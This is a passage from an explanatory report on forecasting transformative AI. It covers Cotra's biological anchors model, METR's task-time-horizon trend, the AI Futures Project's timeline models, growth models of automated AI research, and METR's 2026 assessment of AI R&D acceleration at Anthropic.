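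k = 2.2 / d

If d is 0.22, ten tokens are enough to detect the model. To go undetected for 10,000 tokens, about the length of a scientific paper, the model needs a d of 0.00022, a thousand times smaller. The scaling law gives the compute needed to reach that value. Epoch reduces this figure because human judges are much worse than a perfect judge. It then projects spending, prices and algorithmic progress much as Cotra did, and the default settings give a median of 2036.

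A model could transform the economy without being able to imitate an expert for 10,000 tokens, so the compute estimate is best read as an upper limit. But it might be too low if writing a convincing paper doesn't require the ability to run the experiments, or if rare but important mistakes hardly affect the average error. The estimate also depends on the scaling law holding far beyond the training runs that researchers used to fit it.

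A model that replaces the biological anchors still has to forecast how quickly developers will get more compute. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares Epoch's spending figures with those of tournament forecasters, and the same comparison for Cotra's model shows how much these inputs matter.

### How the inputs turned out

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters predicted quantities similar to several of Cotra's inputs. The table compares their forecasts and Cotra's with the trends that John Crox reported in *The Takeoff Speeds Model Predicts We May Be Entering Crunch Time* (2025), mostly from Epoch's data.

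| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Measured by early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.5–2.3 years |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 0.8 years |
| Computation needed halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years | 0.6 years |
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) | about $400 million (GPT-4.5) |

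The comparison is rough, because Cotra's rates were for 2025 to 2100 and the superforecasters' rate for algorithms was for image classification only. Even so, the superforecasters did badly on spending. According to Hadshar, developers' spending had passed the superforecasters' 2024 figure by 2023. Putting the superforecasters' forecasts into Cotra's model gives a median of about 2090, so her critics could have made the forecast much worse by trying to correct it with the views of people with excellent forecasting records.

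Cotra's record on spending is mixed. She overestimated spending on a training run in 2025, but she expected growth to slow from then on. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* had found that costs grew about threefold a year between 2009 and 2022. In early 2025 they were still growing about 2.5-fold a year, whereas her model assumed growth of about a third a year.

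Cotra's biggest mistake was underestimating how quickly algorithms improve. Her estimate was 30% a year, while Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), puts actual progress at 200%. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a different method and estimates a similar rate, with algorithms becoming about 3.5 times as efficient each year.

Cotra had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet's performance halved every 16 months, and then assumed slower progress for a transformative model. Later research found that the rate can differ tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard tasks, where more improvements are left to find. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Using the 16-month figure unchanged would have moved the date in the worked example from 2045 to about 2040. Cotra's adjustment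 therefore made the estimate less accurate, but the 16-month halving time was already much too long.

Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* (2022) also noted that she had put most of her effort into the anchors and relatively little into the trends.

### The worked example with corrected inputs

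The table shows the medium anchor recalculated with the growth rates in Alexander's article. The compute used for the largest training run grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms add a threefold yearly gain, so effective compute grows about 10.7-fold a year. The figures for the computation needed (3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms) and the amount affordable in 2025 (4 × 10²⁶ FLOP) are still Cotra's.

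| Version | Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Affordable in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 1.7× | 1.3× | 2045 |
| Compute corrected | 3.6× | 1.3× | 2036 |
| Algorithms corrected | 1.7× | 3.0× | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 3.6× | 3.0× | 2030 |

Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress changes the forecast more than correcting compute because it also changes the starting point. If algorithms improve threefold each year from 2020 to 2025, the computation needed falls by a factor of 243 before the projection begins, compared with a factor of four at the original rate.

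Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor matter less. With the original inputs, the short and long horizons gave dates 22 years apart, in 2036 and 2058. With both corrections, they give 2027 and 2034, seven years apart. If growth continues at this rate, people who disagree strongly about training horizons should disagree much less about dates.

Spending may not keep growing this fast for long. If it grows 2.5-fold a year from $1 billion in 2025, the training run in the corrected example costs about $130 billion in 2030. Crox thinks spending on that scale is unlikely unless AI already seems very close to AGI, and he includes a slowdown in his own scenarios. The 2034 date for the long horizon is particularly doubtful, because developers would have to keep increasing their spending well past Cotra's cap.

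Alexander cites Crox's work as evidence that correcting the inputs is enough to produce a date of 2030. Crox updated a later model by Tom Davidson, which also accounts for AI helping with AI research. Crox's corrected growth rates alone moved that model's date for full automation only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift to 2030 came from a much lower estimate of the computation needed, based on his judgement that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That percentage is hard to measure, so the 2030 date is less certain than the growth rates.

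### How much of the model has held up

Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, judges the model generously overall. He says AI has advanced largely because developers used more compute, as Cotra expected, and that effective compute has been a useful way to track that progress. He also finds that the strange anchors did little harm, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the result. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that two absurd estimates that happen to cancel out are a reason to distrust whoever produced them, and that Yudkowsky's forecast was better.

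The anchors are still mostly untested. GPT-4.5 used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is equivalent to at least 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020 because algorithms have become 243 times better since then. That is above the median for the lifetime anchor, and GPT-4.5 was not transformative, so Cotra was probably right to give that anchor only 5% weight. But the short-horizon anchor requires about 400 times as much compute as GPT-4.5's 2020 equivalent, and the medium-horizon anchor about a million times as much, so the success of scaling so far doesn't show which of them is right.

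Cotra's short horizon means that developers could train a transformative model on very frequent learning signals, even if the finished model worked on projects lasting months. Alexander thinks this horizon is already ruled out, because AI can do most tasks that take people seconds and has not become transformative. He confuses the training horizon with the length of the tasks a trained model can do. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next word can now do tasks that take people hours, which, if anything, makes the short horizon more plausible.

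The biological anchors model also leaves out a source of progress that has become important since 2024. Developers now improve an AI's answers by letting it compute for longer when it responds, which adds nothing to its training compute. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* cites an estimate that GPT-5 took only about two and a half times as much compute to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before. The post treats this as the kind of change Yudkowsky had predicted. Alexander considers it too small to matter much in a model that spans twelve orders of magnitude, and a commenter on the post argues that the extra computation soon costs more than hiring people.

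A reviewer of Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* argued that other forecasters should use her framework with their own inputs rather than just average her date with dates from other methods. Several have used the framework this way. Davidson's model and Epoch's later GATE model both estimate the computation needed the way Cotra does, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

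Cotra used a wide probability distribution for the computation needed but single values for how fast computing prices would fall and algorithms would improve. Treating those rates as uncertain too would have given a range that better reflected the uncertainty. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom Alexander quotes, criticised the model as overconfident for this reason. Alexander notes that the model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect.

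## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

Forecasters can measure what AI systems can already do and extend the trend, without guessing how much computation a transformative model needs. The best-known measurement is METR's task time horizon, which describes an AI's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human expert. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. The AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster than the expert, so the horizon is not the length of time it can work unattended.

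### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in a molecular simulation's input files takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. Software scores every task.

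METR hired professionals with about five years' experience and timed them attempting most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one expert needs one hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR had no usable timings, its researchers estimated the length.

Each AI then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

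chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the AI's 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) gives the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is two hours and β is 0.86, the AI's 80% horizon is 24 minutes, and it has a 23% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

A model can consistently succeed at some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and consistently fail at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

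### The trend since 2019

The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate.

METR revised the measurement in January 2026. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which take at least eight hours, up from 14 before. The table shows the doubling time under each version, based on models released up to late 2025.

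| Period | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(METR didn't retest the oldest models, so both figures for the whole period use their original scores.)

The choice of tasks affects the trend. The revision lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. But the original tasks also show faster progress since 2024, so the revision alone didn't create the acceleration.

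The faster growth may still be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a post responding to the revision, calculates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It links the faster pace to reinforcement learning and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. Companies can increase their spending on it quickly while the amount is small, but after that it can't grow much faster than their total compute spending.

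By November 2026, there was no sign of that slowdown. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new METR results from a suite with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is still a tenfold increase each year.

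### From a trend to a date

At the end of 2025, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 400 times as long, so the horizon has to double about 8.6 times to reach a year. The table shows how long that would take, counting from Opus 4.5's release in November 2025.

| First doubling takes | All doublings equal | Each doubling 10% shorter than the last |
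|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5.0 years (late 2030) | 3.5 years (spring 2029) |
| 4 months | 2.9 years (autumn 2028) | 2.0 years (late 2027) |

These dates are for 50% success. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter, it needs another 2.3 doublings to reach a year, which adds about nine months if each doubling takes four months.

The calculation is easy, but the forecaster has to decide how long the horizon must be before AI can do the job in question, and whether it will keep doubling at the same rate. The forecaster can't determine either from the trend itself.

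### The AI Futures Project's first model and its critic

The AI Futures Project published its first timelines model with *AI 2027* in April 2025. The model forecast when AI would reach the "superhuman coder" milestone, which is slightly more demanding than the automated coder. One version extended METR's trend until the time horizon was long enough for that milestone. The other estimated when AI would get top scores on a set of AI research tasks, then added time for the differences between those tasks and real work. The two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's own median was 2030, because he allowed for the model being wrong or incomplete.

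In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of this model. One of its main objections was to a curve in which each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. The curve becomes infinite on a fixed date, as in Roodman's model of economic growth. If the first doubling takes four months, that date is 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months away.

As a result, the AI's current ability hardly affects the forecast. If the best AI at the end of 2025 had a horizon of five seconds instead of five hours, it would reach a working year almost four years later with equal four-month doublings, but less than one year later on the shrinking curve. titotal objected that a curve like this gives an early date almost regardless of the evidence, and that the historical data offered little support for it. METR also found that, for models up to March 2025, an ordinary exponential fitted the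 data much better than a hyperbolic curve, which, like the shrinking curve, becomes infinite on a fixed date.

Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model. In July 2025 he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections and partly because of evidence that AI tools had slowed some experienced programmers down. The project kept the idea that doublings will eventually get shorter. Somebody who can carry out a one-year project already has most of the skills needed for a two-year one, and an AI that outperforms people on projects of every length would have an infinite horizon. These are good reasons to expect the trend to bend upwards at some point, but they don't show when it will, or justify the 10% figure.

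### How the medians moved

The project's next model, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, predicts the horizon from effective compute instead of from the date. It estimates how much effective compute AI needs to reach the required horizon, then when the leading company will have that much. Slower growth in compute therefore makes the forecast date later, and AI that speeds up research makes it earlier.

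The table gives the authors' medians for the automated coder, which moved earlier again in November 2026.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the change in April. The update uses METR's revised tasks and adds results from newer models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The update also gives some weight to the rapid growth in sales of coding agents and to researchers at AI companies who expected automation even sooner.

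A simplified calculation shows how much the two changes to Kokotajlo's inputs matter. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of roughly one hour in February 2026. If that horizon doubled every 5.5 months, it would reach three working years in late 2031. Lowering the requirement to one working year moves the date about nine months earlier, and shortening the doubling time to four months moves it another 16 months earlier, to autumn 2029. Kokotajlo's median was earlier still because the full model allows for shrinking doubling times and for AI speeding up research.

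The doubling time comes from data, but the required horizon is mostly a judgement. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of it to a third after seeing one impressive model.

### Too few long tasks

METR estimated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or over a year of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's task suite was nearly saturated, with few tasks left that the best models couldn't do. Of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. METR had no tasks over 30 hours and had timed people on only five of the 31 that took eight hours or more. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

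Because there are so few long tasks, arbitrary choices can change the result by hours. When METR left out publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven. In another test, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its horizon fell to nine hours, even though the changed data showed better performance than the real data. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made METR's curve slope more gently, so it stayed above 50% for longer tasks.

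The estimated doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) analysed uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. An error that affects all models in the same way shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. But if METR's strongest experts tended to attempt the hardest tasks, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, and the slope could be wrong as well.

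A doubling in task length may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had horizons of about four to six minutes, so the fast trends since 2023 and 2024 probably include some growth through this easier range. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and growth has continued well beyond 30 minutes.

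### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, unlike most jobs. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the AI is working. AI did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but it improved about as fast on both. If that continues, messiness would delay automation by some number of doublings in task length without slowing the trend.

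The experts METR timed were also new to the projects. In a small test on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it, and AI performed about as well as one would expect from the contractors' times. An AI with an eight-hour horizon may therefore be able to do only tasks that take an experienced employee half an hour to an hour and a half.

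AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents affect the company's research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

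Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from OpenAI and Google contradict the METR trend. He extends the trend to get an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026, but estimates that the horizon on real work is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Part of the gap comes from comparing different models, but when he compares the same ones, the extrapolated horizon is still 33 times his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times his estimate for Google. He also finds that the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies.

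This is serious evidence against reading METR's horizons as a measure of what AI can do in a job, but the 80% figures probably exaggerate the gap. Naam discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. If 15% of tasks of every length were impossible, the AI in the earlier example, with a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, would see its 50% horizon fall only to about 80 minutes, but its 80% horizon would fall to about five. OpenAI's agents fit this pattern fairly well, since they succeeded nearly half the time on tasks of two to four hours but had an 80% horizon of only 12 minutes. Impossible tasks wouldn't explain the slow growth, though four months is a short period for judging a trend.

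Tasks that require judgement may be a harder problem than messy ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI in METR's November suite, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where software can check the answer, so progress on METR's older tasks may be a poor guide to progress on work such as choosing a research direction.

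### Is there a horizon at which coding is automated?

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project has called METR's measure the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. But Lifland and colleagues acknowledged in August 2026 that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. An AI could complete year-long projects with clear instructions and still be unable to replace engineers who decide what to build and settle disagreements with colleagues.

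The required horizon could also be much shorter than a year. METR counts only tasks that people can't easily split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are not a thousand-hour task. Cotra points out that it is nearly impossible to divide an hour of debugging among several people, but a team can split up a month-long project and should nearly always split up one that takes years. Perhaps few software projects are a year long in METR's sense. If so, AI agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size by dividing the work among themselves.

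Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project they are working on, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could take two months. But she expects it to work for a surprisingly large class of projects. In the earlier calculation, lowering the requirement from a year to 80 hours removes 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half at four months per doubling.

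### Coding speedup and revenue

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two measures that they hoped would avoid this problem. Their favourite is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. The speedup an automated coder would provide is easier to estimate than the length of its horizon. They also expect the trend in uplift to stay closer to a plain exponential, so the forecast depends less on whether doublings get shorter.

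The simple version of the method extrapolates uplift minus one, because an uplift of one means that AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo's median estimates work as follows:

1. AI currently doubles engineers' speed, so uplift minus one is 1.
2. An automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, so uplift minus one has to reach 19.
3. That takes 4.2 doublings.
4. At five months per doubling, the wait is about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

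Nobody has measured current uplift well. METR's study found 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in an internal survey, but they may overrate a tool their own company makes. With the other inputs unchanged, starting from 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to about September 2027. The pace is uncertain too. The Anthropic surveys imply a doubling every two months, or every 3.5 months after correcting for an unusually strong model, but Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to other researchers.

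The other new measure is the leading AI developer's annual revenue, which is much easier to observe. Lifland and colleagues compare it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and find that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. They extend this trend to the revenue they expect when an automated coder arrives. But that expected revenue is also a guess, and revenue depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses for customers instead of research. Lifland and colleagues give uplift the most weight.

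All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. But the methods are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. He chose the inputs for all of them, and the authors admit that they may have favoured values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. The methods also share the same projection of effective compute, so an error in that projection would affect all three dates.

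## Adding the effect of AI that does AI research

Extending a trend in task length or coding speed can leave out the feedback that occurs when AI speeds up AI research and the resulting better AI speeds it up further. The strength of this feedback largely determines whether a forecast is a few years or several decades. If it is strong, AI could go from running AI research to outperforming every human expert within months. If it is weak, a company that automates its research progresses faster for a while, then has to wait for more chips and data as before. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

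### A growth model for software

Economists often model research with two opposing effects. More effort produces faster progress, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Applied to AI software, the model is:

growth rate of S = c × R^λ / S^β

- S is the efficiency of the software. When S doubles, the same chips do twice as much AI work.
- R is research effort, and c is a constant.
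- λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is 1 if twice the effort gives twice the progress, and lower if people working in parallel get in each other's way.
- β measures how quickly software gets harder to improve.

The ratio of the two effects, r = λ/β, determines how the time needed to double S changes once AI does all the research. Suppose the stock of chips is fixed and λ is 1. Each doubling of S lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to S, and the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(1 − 1/r). Doubling S therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r), and the next doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

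If r is 1.2, that factor is 2^(−0.17), or 0.89, so each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before. If r is 0.7, the factor is 2^0.43, or 1.35, so each doubling takes 35% longer. The table uses an assumed length of three months for the first doubling.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 1 month | 1.6 years |
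| 1.0 | the same | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 3.6 years | 13.4 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. If algorithms improved threefold each year, as Alexander estimated, ten doublings would take a little over six years. With r at 0.7, automated research starts out much faster than that pace, but it is slower than that pace by the fifth doubling unless the company gets more chips.

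Forecasters call the case where r is above 1 a software-only intelligence explosion, because progress keeps speeding up even if the stock of chips doesn't grow. A penalty for parallel work makes progress speed up or slow down more gradually, but the dividing line stays at r = 1. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 1.2, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the last. The explosion must eventually end, because software can't become infinitely efficient.

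A small error in r can therefore turn a forecast of two years into one of more than ten. r is hard to estimate precisely from past data because the numbers of researchers and chips grew at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

### Experiments need chips

The main objection to a software-only explosion is that AI research depends on experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, and his frequent co-author Tamay Besiroglu argue that if a company had a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips, most of them would be waiting for results. In a conversation with Kokotajlo hosted by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil accepts that better AI would use a fixed pool of chips more efficiently, but doubts that these gains could continue through many orders of magnitude and deliver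 something like ten years of progress in six months.

The objection can be built into the growth model. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a version used by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the computing power used for research experiments. If compute stays fixed, doubling the labour makes progress only 46% faster. If r would be 1.5 with labour and chips growing together, then with chips fixed it drops to 0.55 × 1.5, or about 0.8, which is too low to sustain the explosion. To stay above 1, r would need to start above 1.8.

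In that version, extra labour always helps a little. A stricter version limits the total speed-up. If a project takes ten days of thinking and coding and two and a half days of waiting for chips, researchers who work ten times as fast finish it 3.6 times as fast, and even infinitely fast researchers finish it at most five times as fast.

One main reply is that more efficient software reduces the compute that many experiments need, so the same chips can run more of them. The other is that AI may get better at choosing which experiments to run, a skill that forecasters call research taste. Both weaken the bottleneck, but neither removes it if Erdil is right that most important innovations work only at large scale, because researchers then have to test them with a large share of the company's chips.

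Until recently, the two sides had little direct evidence to argue over. The best evidence now comes from inside Anthropic.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and occupied the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees. The team interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's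 systems or unreleased models.

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the benchmark-based Epoch Capabilities Index, and compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
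| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

The main estimate is that Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in one year. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

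The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, those with clear instructions and a checkable answer. AP (2026) reported more broadly that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's data can't establish that speedup for messy work or tasks that require judgement.

People outside Anthropic could easily have missed the speedup. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz explains that the company's public models alone could suggest a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. Adding its recent internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. He reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

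### The cause of the speed-up and what Anthropic redacted

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Progress can also speed up without AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and linked it to reasoning models, a new kind of model that works through a problem at length before answering. But reasoning models had already arrived during METR's comparison period, so they don't easily explain why Anthropic's progress sped up again afterwards.

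Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. METR could freely state its conclusions and identify which ones depended on redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But Anthropic removed METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, along with much of its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

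Outsiders can therefore check the estimate of 1.9 much better than they can check the 80%. Mowshowitz believes the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public figures, and he may be right. METR is more guarded. It says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about them.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives two conditions for meeting it. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, the speed-up must plausibly come from AI automating that research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

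In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on the observed effect of current models.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

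### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra considers METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She works at METR but took no part in the study and read only the public version. Her main point is that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two if it has doubled the pace of progress overall. She gets there in three steps:

1. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms. If each used to contribute half and training compute stays on its old trend, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, then widens this to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.
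2. Better algorithms require researchers and experiments. If these matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers have to be four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic can't hire enough people to make up for this, so the speed-up from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace. This brings the figure to about ten.

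A tenfold speed-up here means that research advances as if every researcher had ten days for each calendar day. Hiring ten times as many researchers would achieve much less, because they would have to coordinate and would duplicate some of each other's work.

Anthropic's staff report a similar figure of about 12. But Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, explains that this figure comes from informal polls in which staff used emoji reactions to show how much the latest model sped up their own work. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized small samples and question framing, and said that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately.

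People also tend to report a bigger gain in speed than in the value of what they produce. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents typically thought AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. They may spend some of the time they save on tasks that weren't worth doing before.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, uses data on Anthropic's code instead of self-reports. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, but every model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, which is doubtful when AI writes most of it. Some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

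So the match between Cotra's ten and the staff's twelve is not strong confirmation. She says her figure could be substantially too high or too low, and the polls could easily be wrong by a similar amount.

### Forecasts after the report

Lifland and colleagues take METR's report to mean that AI's contribution alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast (crediting AI with 80% of a doubling gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74). That is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November.

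They tried several ways to turn the new evidence into a date for a superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of each research task AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
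| Davidson's simple model, if a software-only explosion happens | Some time in 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Their own model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

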